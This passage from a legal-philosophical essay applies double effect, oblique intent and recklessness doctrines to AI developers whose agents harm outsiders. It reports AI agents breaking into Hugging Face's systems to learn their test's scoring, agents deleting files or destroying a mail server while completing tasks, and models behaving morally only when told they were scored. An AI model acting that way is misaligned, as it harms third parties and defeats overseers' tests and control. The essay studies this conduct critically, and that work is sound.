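Quinn replies more directly that the terror bomber treats the victims as "material to be strategically shaped or framed by his agency". Quinn regarded this as a wrong done to the victims, and not just a flaw in the pilot's character. This explains why intention would matter, but it will not persuade someone who thinks that being killed gives the victims of both bombers the same complaint.

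Thomson and Scanlon's objection seems strong when applied to one completed act. A hotel whose website went down for a day has lost the same bookings whatever the agent was trying to do. The objection is much weaker when a developer is deciding how an agent should choose among plans across millions of tasks, because Scanlon agrees that intentions matter in deliberation. An agent that is willing to use other people's systems as tools will find ways of doing so that its developer did not foresee. Double effect is therefore easier to defend as a rule for designing agents than as a rule for deciding who should pay.

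### Where law has adopted something similar

The closest legal equivalent to double effect is in the law of war. Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions, forbids armies to target civilians. Article 51 also forbids an attack if the expected incidental harm to civilians would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated". These rules resemble double effect's conditions on means and proportion.

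Article 57 adds something like Walzer's requirement. Those planning an attack must take all feasible precautions to avoid or minimise civilian harm, and must give effective warning unless circumstances prevent it. If several targets offer a similar advantage, they must choose the one likely to endanger civilians least. They must also call off an attack if it becomes apparent that the harm would be excessive. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) explains that incidental harm can be lawful only if the attacker both took all feasible precautions and did not expect excessive harm.

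These rules judge a decision by what the attacker expected when making it. They are also more specific than the principle of double effect. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that the usual tactical bomber example includes no duty to warn anyone.

American constitutional law uses the distinction between intended and foreseen harm without the other conditions of double effect. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), Helen Feeney challenged a law that put all qualified veterans ahead of everyone else for state civil service jobs. Almost all the veterans were men, and she had ranked below men with lower test scores. The U.S. Supreme Court acknowledged that the effect on women was foreseeable, but held that a legislature has a discriminatory purpose only if it acts at least partly "because of," not merely "in spite of," the harm to a group.

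The Court upheld the preference for veterans and considered its degree constitutionally irrelevant. A legislature could therefore impose a large foreseen disadvantage on women without showing that a smaller preference would have served veterans less well. If courts applied the same test to a developer, the developer could cause any amount of foreseen damage as long as it did not want that damage.

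The U.S. Supreme Court relied on *Feeney* in *Vacco v. Quill* (1997), a challenge to New York's ban on assisted suicide. The challengers argued that New York treated similar patients unequally by banning assisted suicide while letting patients refuse life-saving treatment. The Court disagreed, partly because a doctor who gives pain relief that may hasten death intends only to relieve pain. A passage reproduced in LSU Law's *Right to Pain Relief* compares the doctor to General Eisenhower, who knew that many of the soldiers he sent to Normandy would die but whose purpose was to liberate Europe.

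The medical example supports double effect less than it seems to. According to research that the Stanford Encyclopedia reviews, opioids rarely hasten death when doctors use them properly, so there is usually no hastened death to justify. The Court also defended terminal sedation, in which doctors keep a dying patient unconscious and may withhold food and water. Timothy Quill, Rebecca Dresser and Dan Brock object that doctors in these cases withdraw life-prolonging treatment to hasten death, which double effect would forbid. The patient's consent seems a better justification than the doctor's intention, but a company whose agent harms a stranger has no such consent.

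### Applying the conditions to AI agents

The agents planned the intrusion into Hugging Face as a means of learning how their test was scored, so it fails the condition on means. It probably also fails the condition that the act be acceptable in itself, since nobody had authorised the access. Even under the more lenient secular version, a better test score could not justify breaking into another company's systems.

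OpenAI's own plan comes closer to satisfying double effect. Measuring what a model can do is a legitimate activity, the information had real value for safety, and the company neither wanted the intrusion nor gained anything from it. But the plan has difficulty meeting Walzer's requirement, because OpenAI was not using the monitoring it already had. It could have watched the agents' reasoning while measuring their abilities, and learned much the same thing in a less harmful way.

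Whether double effect permits the booking fleet's harm depends on proportion, because the other conditions are met. Booking a room is acceptable in itself, nobody wants the hotel's website to fail, and the booking would work just as well if the site stayed up. If each of the ten million tasks is worth a dollar to the user, the fleet produces $10 million of benefit a year against $200,000 of damage, a ratio of fifty to one.

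That total doesn't show that the users get the benefit while a hundred outsiders lose $2,000 each. The principle has no rule about how to distribute gains and losses. The Catholic writer Peter Cataldo lists five things to consider, including how bad the harm is, how certain it is, and how strong the duty to prevent it is, but he doesn't say how much weight each should have. The booking fleet example supports critics such as Nancy Davis and Alison McIntyre, who argue that once someone spells out when a benefit is large enough, those more specific rules determine what is permitted and double effect adds nothing.

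Walzer's requirement gives a little more guidance. Suppose making agents wait between visits to a website would cost half a cent per task, or $50,000 a year, and would prevent $100,000 of damage, half the total. The developer should clearly do it. Having a person check every booking would prevent the other $100,000 of damage, but might cost five cents per task, or $500,000. Walzer requires some sacrifice to protect outsiders, but it is unclear whether he would require this one.

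Quinn's version treats the fleet more strictly, because the agent deliberately uses the hotel's website and that use causes the failure. A hotel with a public booking page has presumably agreed to ordinary use of it, but not to thousands of visits an hour from one agent.

The calculation also depends on which decision is being judged. Each booking carries a one-in-100,000 risk, but a developer who releases the whole fleet can be almost certain that it will harm someone. The law sometimes treats that degree of certainty much like intention.

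### Double effect as a design rule

A developer that adopted the principle would build agents that never harm outsiders as a means to their goals. The agents would also treat harmful side effects on outsiders as reasons against an action, and look for less harmful methods even if those were slower or more expensive.

The ban on harmful means needs a definition of harm. An agent that negotiates a cheaper room uses the hotel's loss of income as a means of saving money, which should be allowed. The ban must cover only harms that outsiders have a right not to suffer, such as unauthorised access, deleted data or fraud. The developer therefore has to decide which acts are wrong in themselves before the agent can apply the rest of the principle.

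Govindarajulu and Bringsjord (2017), in *On Automating the Doctrine of Double Effect*, tried to turn the conditions into a program, using a formal logic that can represent what an agent knows, intends and ought to do. An action passes if it is not forbidden, its net benefit exceeds a set threshold, the agent intends a good effect and no bad ones, and no bad effect is a means to a good one. To check whether a bad effect is a means, the program deletes every statement about the things involved in the harm and tests whether the good effect still follows.

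The program was tested on two trolley problems. In one, an agent can save two people by diverting the trolley onto a track where it will kill one person. If that person is deleted from the description, the two are still saved, so the death is a side effect. In the other, the agent can save the two only by pushing someone in front of the trolley. Without that person, nothing stops the trolley. The program permitted the diversion and rejected the push, as many people do.

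Govindarajulu and Bringsjord acknowledge that their test gives odd results when the harm and the benefit involve the same object. In the case of the booking fleet, deleting the hotel's website from the description makes the booking impossible, so the program would wrongly classify the website's failure as a means of making the booking. The program also had no way to represent uncertainty, so it could not handle a one-in-100,000 risk.

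The largest obstacle to applying the principle of double effect is the need to know the agent's intentions. Govindarajulu and Bringsjord imagine two self-driving cars that each hit a dog to avoid a person, one of which has learned to enjoy killing dogs. That car violates the principle, even though both behave identically. They conclude that compliance can't be verified in a system whose inner workings are hidden, because asking the system about its intentions means trusting its answer.

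A behavioural test partly avoids this obstacle. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses a definition of intent by Ward and colleagues, much like Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's. A developer could apply this definition by giving an agent the scoring rules for its test and seeing whether it still breaks into another company to find them. Repeated trials would provide evidence about the agent's plan without relying on its own explanations.

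Other researchers have continued the work in formal logic. *Formalizing Kantian Ethics* (2026) describes a system that works out what would happen if everyone murdered rival candidates to get a job, and so forbids doing it. Someone has to supply the relevant facts, such as that a murderer cannot keep the job if another candidate murders them first. An agent that works on the open internet would need an enormous number of such facts.

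Developers of language models are more likely to teach moral principles through training. In *Emergent alignment and the projectability of ethical personas*, Del Pinal, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained a small model on answers revised to fit one of four written constitutions. The one based on Kantian ethics comes closest to the condition on means, because it forbids treating people merely as means to others' goals. Training on only one kind of harmful request, such as harassment, also made the models safer on other kinds, and when asked about their beliefs, the models expressed the ethical outlook they had been trained on. The researchers measured responses to harmful requests and agreement with moral statements, so it is still unknown whether such a model would avoid harmful means when working as an agent.

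A language model's answers to ethical questions can differ from its behavior. *Analyzing the Ethical Logic of Eight Large Language Models* (2025) found that models, like people, judge diverting a trolley differently from pushing someone in front of it. *Characterizing When Language Models Take Harmful Actions to Protect Their Assigned Goals* (Jaipersaud and Creager, 2026) instead made a model, Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, choose between losing a goal and doing something harmful to save it. The model leaned further towards harm as the goal became more important and away from it as the harm became more severe. These two factors explained over half of the variation in its choices.

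The model therefore weighed harmful means against benefits, whereas the traditional principle would forbid such means. It might still comply with the secular version, which only requires a stronger justification for using harm as a means than for causing it as a side effect. To find out, researchers would have to present the same harms as side effects and see whether the model accepted them more readily.

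Coding agents often choose harmful means when harmless ones are available. *VeriHarm-Bench* (Chen, Wei and colleagues, 2026) gave leading agents 150 ordinary-looking tasks. The agents completed 95% of them, but in 58% of all cases they completed the task and also caused a specified harm. In one task, the user wanted a script that would merge two files without adding the same content twice if it ran again. An agent achieved this by emptying the second file, though it could have left a note that the merge was done. The researchers selected tasks on which earlier agents had caused harm, so the rate in ordinary work would be much lower.

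*Agents of Chaos* (2026) describes an agent that destroyed its own mail server to protect someone's secret, which also cut off its owner's email. It could have asked the person to change their password instead. An agent that considered less harmful options before acting might have avoided both harms.

*HarvestBench* (Brazilek, Tidmarsh and colleagues, 2026) also offers a way to measure Walzer's requirement. Nine models directed tractors in a simulated harvest. When an animal blocked the way, the model could drive over it without penalty or go around it, which usually used two units of fuel. The tractors had enough fuel to finish the harvest without killing anything. All the models avoided rocks, which damaged the tractor, so they understood the controls.

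When the instructions said that the crew's morality would be scored, five of the six models with reasoning switched on killed fewer than 6% of the animals they met. Without that instruction, all six killed more than 84%. With the moral instruction still in place, adding four lines about how the tractor worked raised one model's kill rate from 4% to 39%. A developer therefore cannot assume that telling an agent to behave morally will prevent such harm. Every model also killed wild animals more often than farm animals, which Brazilek and colleagues interpret as concern for the farmer's property. If agents make the same distinction elsewhere, third parties will get less protection than the deployer.

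A developer that released an agent without testing for any of this would be easier to blame if the agent then used an outsider's property as a means. *Towards Responsible AI* (2025) suggests holding manufacturers to a higher standard when their agents cause harm intentionally than when the harm is accidental. The developer's fault would lie in how it built and tested the agent, so a court would not have to pretend that the developer shared the agent's intention.

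### Compensation for permitted harm

Even if an act satisfies every condition of double effect, the person who did it may still owe something to those it harmed. The doctrine concerns whether an act is permissible, and Gould argues that responsibility is a separate matter. The nineteenth-century philosopher Henry Sidgwick held that people are responsible for the consequences they foresee, whether or not they want them. Gould concludes that "even permissible injuries call for reparation".

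It could therefore be right both to keep the booking fleet running and to pay each hotel for its losses. Full compensation would cost two cents per task. A company that said it could not afford this would cast doubt on its claim that the fleet's benefits far outweigh the harm.

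## Side effects so certain that the law treats them as intended

The doctrine of double effect can excuse someone who causes a harm they were sure would happen, if they did not aim at it. Criminal courts can treat such a harm as intended. The Law Commission's standard example, which Ashton quotes, is a man who puts a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He needs the plane to be destroyed, but he does not need the passengers to die and might be relieved if they survived. Nearly everyone would still consider him a murderer.

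His state of mind towards the passengers is oblique intent. He had as much control over whether they died as someone who wanted them dead, and was just as sure they would. Accepting his excuse would also be impractical, because almost any defendant can describe a harm as a side effect of something else, as the sophisticated terror bomber did, and philosophers don't agree on how to tell which descriptions to accept. A jury applying a rule based on certainty can instead ask whether the deaths were certain and whether he knew it.

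### How certain the harm must be

The leading English case is the House of Lords' *Regina v. Woollin* (1998). A man lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. Prosecutors did not argue that he wanted to kill or seriously injure the child. But under English law, a person who kills while intending serious injury is guilty of murder, so the jury had to decide whether he had intended such an injury without wanting it. The trial judge told jurors they could find this intent if the father realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they convicted him of murder.

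The Lords substituted a manslaughter conviction, because taking a substantial risk is recklessness. If a defendant did not aim at the harm, jurors may find that he intended it only if they are sure that death or serious injury was virtually certain to result from what he did, barring some unforeseen intervention, and that he appreciated this.

English judges had struggled to settle on this threshold. In *Hyam*, a case from the 1970s, a woman set fire to a rival's house and killed the rival's children. Three judges upheld her murder conviction, but one required that she had foreseen serious harm as highly probable, another as probable, and the third as a serious risk. Lord Steyn, who gave the main speech in *Woollin*, preferred virtual certainty because it was simple and kept murder distinct from manslaughter. He accepted that it might let some very blameworthy people avoid a murder conviction,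 such as a terrorist whose bomb kills a disposal expert but who did not foresee that death as virtually certain. A judge could still impose a life sentence for manslaughter.

Lord Steyn also wrote that "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result", but a later appeal court held that *Woollin* had not laid down a substantive rule of law, according to a summary by LCCSA, an association of London criminal solicitors. Virtual certainty allows jurors to find intention but does not require them to. The Model Penal Code keeps knowledge separate from purpose, but treats a killing done with either as murder.

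American tort law has a similar rule, best known from *Garratt v. Dailey* (1955). Five-year-old Brian Dailey moved a garden chair as Ruth Garratt was about to sit down, and she fell and broke her hip. The trial judge found that he had not meant to hurt or embarrass her. The Washington Supreme Court held that he could still be liable for battery, an intentional tort, if he knew with substantial certainty that she would try to sit where the chair had been. The trial judge reconsidered, found that Brian had known this, and awarded her $11,000.

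The American Law Institute's *Restatement (Third) of Torts*, an influential summary of American tort law, defines intent in its first section. A person intends a consequence if they act with the purpose of producing it or knowing that it is substantially certain to result. A finding of intent can expose a company to punitive damages, which go beyond compensating the victim. It can also make it harder for the victim to collect, because liability insurance commonly excludes harm that the policyholder expected or intended. If a hotel proved intent against a small deployer, the insurer might refuse to cover the damages and the deployer might be unable to pay them.

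### Ashton's definition of oblique intent

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition of intention does not cover the passengers' deaths. In *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, Ashton (2021) gives the plane's owner a choice between planting the bomb and going shopping. The insurance money is worth 100 to him, shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth a negative amount, k. If the passengers were going to die whatever he did, he would still plant the bomb, because 100 + k is more than 1 + k, so their deaths were not his reason for planting it.

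Ashton adds a definition of oblique intent to deal with this. Suppose that someone takes an action a in order to bring about a result Y. They obliquely intend a separate result X if, by their own estimate, at least one of these conditions holds:

P(X | a) > C

P(X | a and Y) > C

The first condition means that the side effect is almost certain if the person takes the action. The second means that it is almost certain if the action also achieves its goal. C is the threshold for "almost certain", which Ashton does not specify.

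The second condition covers cases such as an unreliable bomb with a 1.5% chance of exploding, where the deaths are too unlikely to meet the first condition. If the bomb explodes and the owner collects his money, the passengers are certain to be dead. Without the second condition, he could escape a murder charge by using a less reliable bomb. A Law Commission draft also covers results the person knew would happen if they succeeded in their purpose. *Woollin* refers only to the results of the defendant's actions, so its test, read literally, might not cover the owner of the unreliable bomb.

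A definition of intention based only on certainty could cover too much. The legal scholar J. C. Smith gave the example of a father who throws his child from a burning house, knowing that the fall will cause serious injury but that the fire would kill the child. Smith argued that a person does not obliquely intend a result they are acting to avoid, and Ashton adopts a version of this exception. It is less clear that the exception covers the father, because he is trying to prevent the child's death, not the injury. A separate defence of necessity seems a better way to protect him.

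Apart from that exception, a court does not need to know what the defendant wanted, which makes oblique intent easier to prove than direct intent. Ashton also expects it to be more important for algorithms, because they are more likely to do criminal harm as a side effect than to aim at it. With C set at 99%, the definition gives these results:

| Action | Side effect | Chance given the action | Chance if the plan succeeds | Obliquely intended? |
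|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plant the unreliable bomb | Passengers die | 1.5% | 100% | Yes |
| Break into an outsider's files to pass a test | Outsider pays $50,000 to clean up | 100% | 100% | Yes |
| Run a test without close monitoring | Agents break into another company | 1% | About 1% | No |
| Make one booking | An outsider suffers damage | 0.001% | About 0.001% | No |
| Run the booking fleet for a year | At least one outsider suffers damage | Almost 100% | Almost 100% | Yes |

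The agent that broke into the files did not directly intend the $50,000 bill, but it obliquely intended it if it knew a bill was certain to follow. The last two rows are more troubling because they describe the same agents doing the same work, yet the answer changes when someone counts the bookings together.

### A hundred expected victims, none known in advance

If incidents happen independently at an average rate of 100 a year, the number in any year approximately follows a Poisson distribution. The chance of a year with no incidents is e^(−100), or about 4 in 10^44, so the developer can be virtually certain that the fleet will harm somebody. A user who runs 1,000 tasks should expect 0.01 incidents, so their chance of causing at least one is 1 − e^(−0.01), or about 1%. In discussing recklessness, Ashton notes that automation can make at least one bad outcome very likely even if each action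 is very safe.

Under the Restatement's commentary, the developer's knowledge would not count as intent. The commentary limits the substantial certainty test to cases in which the defendant knows that the harm will fall on a particular victim, or on a member of a small class of potential victims within a localised area. If the fleet deals with 200,000 businesses and the risk is spread evenly, each has about a one-in-2,000 chance of suffering an incident in a given year. The developer is practically certain that some business will suffer damage, but knows that any particular business is very unlikely to.

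Without this limit, running a railway or building a skyscraper would be an intentional tort, because a large enough project is practically certain to injure someone. The fleet's chance of having harmed someone passes 99% after about 460,000 tasks, or 17 days. It would be strange if the developer became an intentional wrongdoer on the seventeenth day without having done anything differently. The developer could also avoid that label, without reducing the harm to hotels, by dividing the fleet among 10,000 companies that each ran 1,000 tasks a year.

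A developer also has more options when it knows who the victim will be. If it knows that its agents will overload one hotel's website, it can keep them away from that site, warn the hotel or ask the hotel's permission. If it knows only that its agents will harm about 100 of 200,000 businesses, it has to make all of them safer or shut them down.

Some courts have been less willing to excuse a defendant who does not know where the harm will fall. In *Bradley v. American Smelting and Refining* (1985), arsenic and cadmium particles from a copper smelter drifted onto a couple's land four miles away. The Washington Supreme Court held that the company had the intent needed for trespass, because it must have known that the particles would land on "someone, somewhere". The couple still had to prove substantial damage. The smelter was certain to spread particles in its ordinary operation, whereas almost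 all of the fleet's bookings harm nobody.

A harder case for the Restatement is a juice company that learns that one bottle in a batch of a million contains a lethal poison. It can't tell which one, and it ships the whole batch across the country to avoid the cost of destroying it. No particular person or small group is in danger, but the company seems about as blameworthy as someone who hands the poisoned bottle to a stranger. It would be perverse to excuse the company because it doesn't know who the victim will be.

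The juice company seems much worse than the booking fleet's developer because its risk is unjustified. Certainty cannot explain the difference, since both are practically certain that they will harm a stranger. If a life is worth $10 million, the poison adds $10 of expected harm to a bottle that might sell for $2. The fleet adds two cents of expected harm to a booking worth a dollar. Ten million justified risks are still justified when added together, although they harm a hundred people who deserve compensation. The limit therefore seems right for the fleet, but it should not protect a company whose risk was unjustified from the start. A rule about recklessness can separate the two cases, because it depends on whether the risk was justified.

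The phrase "localised area" also needs adapting to software. Suppose 40 of the fleet's 100 annual incidents happen at thirty hotels that use the same old booking system. The hotels are in different countries, but they form a small group that the developer can identify and avoid, so it would make little sense to treat them differently from thirty hotels on one street.

### What people call intentional

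Jurors may not follow these rules closely if, as Knobe found, people are readier to call a result intentional when they disapprove of it. In *Intentional Action and Side Effects in Ordinary Language* (2003), Knobe gave 78 people in a Manhattan park one of two stories. In both, a vice-president tells the chairman of a company's board that a new programme will increase profits. Half the people read that the programme would also harm the environment, and half that it would help the environment. In both versions, the chairman says that he does not care about the environment and only wants to make money, and he orders the programme to go ahead. The predicted effect then occurs.

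When the effect was harmful, 82% said the chairman had brought it about intentionally, compared with 23% when it was helpful. Knobe found a similar difference with a story about a lieutenant whose order moved soldiers into or out of the line of fire. In that case, 77% called the harm intentional and 30% called the help intentional. Participants who assigned more praise or blame were also more likely to call the effect intentional.

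The chairman was equally certain of the side effect in both stories, so a rule based on certainty would treat both side effects as intended. Most people judged the harm intentional, as the rule would, but not the help. Jurors with the same tendency might find intent even when nobody at a company had been close to certain of the harm. The trial judge in *Woollin* also invited this mistake by giving jurors a lower threshold than the law allowed.

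People may respond differently when an AI agent causes the harm. Carro and Lagnado (2026), in *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment*, gave 50 people a story in which a user tells an AI system to make money and it decides to hack bank accounts. On a scale from 0 to 100, participants rated the AI's blame at 78 on average and the user's at 45. They also rated the AI as better able to foresee the outcome, at 68 against the user's 38. In a second experiment, when the user told the AI to hack the accounts, the user's blame rose to 87 and the AI's fell to 47.

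This experiment differed from Knobe's because the hacking was a means of making money and participants did not say whether anyone had acted intentionally. Still, it suggests that jurors may focus on the agent, which cannot be a defendant. In another experiment, Carro and Lagnado added the developer to the story. Participants considered the developer an important cause and therefore attributed less to the user, but no less to the AI. The evidence on blame is mixed, since Carro and Lagnado also cite a study by Stuart and Kneer in which people blamed a robot less than a human or a corporation for the same farming decision.

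### What a knowledge rule would ask of developers

With the Restatement's limit in place, a knowledge rule would require little of a developer before it released an agent, unless tests had already shown that the agent was practically certain to harm someone identifiable. The rule would matter mainly after release. Suppose a hotel complains that booking agents crash its website every Friday, and the developer can see from its logs that this is true. If the developer let the agents return the next Friday, it could not claim that the damage was accidental. The developer would need a way for outsiders to report harm, someone with the authority to act on the reports, and a way to keep agents away from a particular site.

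The rule would probably not have applied to OpenAI's conduct before the Hugging Face intrusion. Even if a court combined what different employees knew, knowing that agents were evading restrictions would not amount to being practically certain that they would break into another company.

A knowledge rule also gives developers a reason not to investigate incidents. Suppose one developer studies its incidents, discovers the thirty vulnerable hotels, and finds that a proper repair will take two months. At the current rate, its agents will cause between six and seven more incidents at those hotels before the repair is finished, and the chance of at least one is about 99.9%. If the developer leaves the agents running during the repair, it knowingly harms a small group. A second developer with identical agents keeps no records, so it does not know about the hotels. Its agents cause the same damage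 for longer, but the rule does not apply to it.

There is some evidence that jurors would make this problem worse. In *Corporate Risk Analysis: A Reckless Act?* (2000), the economist W. Kip Viscusi surveyed almost 500 people eligible for jury service about car makers that had sold a dangerous design. Participants tended to punish a company more severely if it had weighed the cost of a safer design against the lives that design would save.

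Wilful blindness is a partial answer. Ashton notes that courts have sometimes treated it as equivalent to knowledge, including in environmental cases against company officers who delegated work to shield themselves from blame. It would cover a developer who suspected that the thirty hotels were in trouble and told staff not to check, but not one who never collected enough data to suspect anything.

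The first developer can avoid this by blocking its agents from the thirty hotels until the repair is ready. It would lose a tiny share of its bookings, so the step is reasonable to demand. The rule would be fairer if it gave a developer a short time to take such a step after discovering the problem, and if a separate duty to keep records applied to the developer who had never looked for it.

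## Recklessness: taking a known and unjustified risk

A developer can rarely be practically certain whom its agent will harm, but it often knows that harm is possible. A person is reckless if they take a known risk without a good enough reason. Recklessness can cover harm that is much less likely than a knowledge rule would require, and the developer can defend itself by showing that the risk was worth taking. The booking fleet's developer could use this defence, but the juice company that ships a poisoned bottle could not.

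### What makes a risk reckless

Recklessness under the Model Penal Code requires awareness, a substantial risk, no justification and a gross deviation from proper conduct.

English courts once held that a person could be reckless about a risk that never crossed their mind, if it would have been obvious to an ordinary adult. The House of Lords abandoned that rule in *R v G* (2003). Two boys aged 11 and 12 had set fire to some newspapers behind a shop and left, expecting the papers to burn out on the concrete. The fire spread and did about £1 million of damage. A jury convicted the boys under the old rule, and the House of Lords quashed the convictions. A person is now reckless about a result only if they are aware of a risk that it will occur and, in the circumstances they know of, it is unreasonable to take that risk. The change protects children who could not have seen the danger, and it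 also protects adults who never bothered to think about it.

The English test sets no minimum size for the risk, so even a small risk is enough if there is no good reason to take it. The Model Penal Code requires a "substantial" risk, and a developer might argue that a one-in-100,000 chance of harm per booking is far too small. But the developer decides whether to release the fleet, not whether to make each booking, and should expect that decision to cause 100 incidents a year. Adding up the risks would be unfair under a knowledge rule, but it is fair under recklessness because we add up the benefits too.

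Whether a risk is justified is easiest to judge one precaution at a time, as in the *Restatement (Third) of Torts*. Under its definition, a person is reckless if they know of the risk (or know facts that would make it obvious to others in their position) and skip a precaution whose burden is so small relative to the risk that skipping it shows indifference.

Suppose the booking fleet's developer knows about the thirty hotels with an old booking system, which suffer 40 of the 100 annual incidents. If the fleet spreads its tasks evenly over 200,000 businesses, those hotels account for 1,500 bookings a year, worth a dollar each. Taken separately, the developer's possible precautions compare as follows:

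| Precaution | Annual cost | Damage prevented | Damage prevented per dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Keep agents away from the thirty hotels | $1,500 | $80,000 | $53 |
| Make agents wait between visits to a website | $50,000 | $100,000 | $2 |
| Have a person check every booking | $500,000 | $100,000 | $0.20 |

A developer that knows these figures and keeps sending agents to the thirty hotels looks reckless. The fleet's overall ratio of fifty dollars of benefit to one of harm does not excuse this, because users would keep nearly all of that benefit if the developer blocked those hotels. The developer should also make its agents wait between visits, but misjudging a two-to-one trade-off is not obviously a gross departure from proper conduct, and seems better described as negligence. The developer is justified in skipping the human check.

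### When German law treats acceptance as intent

German criminal law has no general category of recklessness between intent and negligence, but its concept of intent includes conditional intent (*dolus eventualis*). A person has conditional intent if they recognise that a result is possible and not remote, and accept it or resign themselves to it for the sake of their goal. A person who sees the risk but seriously trusts that the result will not happen is only negligent.

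A person can accept a result without welcoming it. In a 1955 case, two men planned to rob an acquaintance. They decided to use a sandbag instead of throttling him with a leather belt, because they were afraid the belt might kill him. The sandbag burst, they used the belt, and he died. Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that they had intended his death, although they would much rather have avoided it.

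In 1890 the jurist Reinhard Frank proposed a test for conditional intent: would the person still have acted if they had been *certain* of the result? The developer who was deciding whether to monitor a test closely valued the test at 100 without monitoring and 80 with it, and would lose 500 from an intrusion. If an intrusion were certain without monitoring, skipping monitoring would be worth −400, so the developer would monitor and therefore lacks conditional intent. But if the whole loss fell on an outsider and the developer ignored it, skipping monitoring would still be worth 100. The developer would skip it even if certain of the intrusion, so it would have conditional intent.

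An advantage of Frank's test is that a developer becomes more culpable the less it cares about outsiders, but a court has to guess what someone would have done in a situation they never faced. Modern German courts instead infer the person's actual attitude from evidence such as how dangerous the act was and what the person stood to lose. In 2016, two men raced through red lights in central Berlin, and one of them hit another car and killed its driver. The Federal Court of Justice overturned both men's murder convictions, partly because the trial court had not properly considered the danger to the racers themselves, but it later upheld a new murder conviction of the man who had hit the car. A developer's own likely losses would similarly be evidence, but not proof, that it trusted its containment to work.

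Germany's hacking offences require intent, and conditional intent is enough. A manager who accepted a possible break-in by an agent might therefore have the required intent, but a court would still have to decide whether the manager, and not just the agent, had obtained the access.

### Three grades of computer damage in American law

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) of 1986 is the main federal law against hacking in the United States. Section 1030(a)(5), as set out in the U.S. Code (2014), divides computer damage into three grades:

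| Provision | What the person must do | State of mind about the damage | Usual maximum sentence for a first offence |
|---|---|---|---|
| (A) | Knowingly send a program, code or command | Intent | 10 years |
| (B) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | Recklessness | 5 years |
| (C) | Intentionally access a computer without authorisation | None required | 1 year |

Provision (B) seems at first to fit a developer that takes too great a risk with an agent. In *AI Gone Rogue*, a legal alert from the law firm Ballard Spahr, Cohen, Hockeimer and Smerconish (2026) suggest that a prosecutor could use the provision against a company that tests a capable hacking agent with its safeguards off. Victims might also use it, because section 1030(g) lets people sue over losses that a violation causes.

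However, recklessness is enough only for the damage, not for the access. The Ninth Circuit's *15.28 Reckless Damage to a Protected Computer* (2019), a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court for California and other western states, first requires proof that the defendant intentionally accessed a computer without authorisation. If that is proved, jurors decide whether the defendant recklessly impaired the "integrity" or "availability" of data or a system. Provision (C) also requires intentional access, but it requires no fault about the damage.

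The definition of damage is another obstacle in the Hugging Face case, where the main harm was a loss of confidentiality. A prosecutor could argue that the attack impaired the integrity of the servers, since Hugging Face had to rebuild some of them. Section 1030(a)(2) covers obtaining information and does not require damage, but it too applies only to intentional access.

The booking fleet probably falls outside all three grades too, but for a different reason. An agent that overloads a hotel's website impairs its availability, which counts as damage. But anyone may visit a booking page, and the Ninth Circuit has held that collecting publicly available data is not access "without authorization", according to Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026). Provisions (B) and (C) therefore probably do not apply, even if the developer was reckless. Provision (A) applies only if the developer intended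 the damage.

### Does a developer "intentionally access" what its agent breaks into?

*United States v. Morris* (1991), decided by the Second Circuit, is the leading case on damage that a program's creator did not want. In 1988 Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell, released a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another, to demonstrate weaknesses in network security. He wanted it to spread unnoticed, so he designed it to check whether each computer already had a copy. Because administrators could block the worm by programming computers to report falsely that they had one, he programmed it to copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that report. He badly underestimated how often it would check. Computers crashed around the country, and dealing with the worm cost between $200 and more than $53,000 at each site.

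Morris argued that prosecutors had to prove he intended the damage. The court disagreed, holding that "intentionally" applied only to the access. Congress had replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in 1986 to exclude "mistaken, inadvertent, or careless" access. Morris received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050.

Cohen and colleagues cite the case because the worm did its damage without further instructions from Morris. That makes it a good precedent for liability when an intentional break-in does more harm than expected, but a much weaker one when the break-in itself was unexpected. Morris did not choose each computer, but he gave the worm four ways into machines he had no right to use, including guessing passwords. OpenAI, by contrast, told its agents to attack test programs with a specified flaw, and the agents chose an outside target themselves.

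The same alert cites *Bowen v. Porsche Cars*, in which a car owner claimed that a remote software update had made his car's communications unit restart repeatedly, draining the battery. According to Seyfarth's *Computers on Wheels* (2021), the court held that intent required only that the access not be "a careless or inadvertent mistake". The case gives little guidance on access that nobody at a company chose, because the owner alleged that Porsche had sent the update or helped to send it, which would make the access deliberate. The court was also deciding only whether the claim could proceed. Porsche denied being able to update the units remotely, and the parties later proposed a settlement.

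In August 2026 the Ninth Circuit considered who accesses a website when an AI agent visits it. Amazon had sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an agent that can shop for its user. The agent sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions, but the user's browser contacts Amazon. According to a Reuters report republished by Stockopedia, one judge asked at the hearing, "Does an AI agent ever have intent?" The court did not need to answer that question, and held that the agent was "a tool, not a person" and that the user, not Perplexity, was accessing Amazon's computers. It so lifted an order that had kept the agent off Amazon's site.

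McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, notes that the court limited its ruling to the facts before it and left tort claims open. Ropes & Gray add that the result might differ if an agent contacted an outsider's servers directly. Whether the booking fleet's developer "accesses" a hotel's computers could therefore depend on whether the agents run on the developer's servers or in the user's browser. That seems a poor basis for liability, since moving the software doesn't change the developer's fault or the hotel's loss.

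In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was running its own agents for its own purposes, so there was no outside user. If the agent was a tool, OpenAI is the obvious candidate for its user. But the law still requires the access to have been intentional. *Ninth Circuit: Your AI Agent Can’t Violate Hacking Law* (Masnick, 2026), an article on the technology site Techdirt, reports a general view that charges are unlikely, partly because no human decided to break in.

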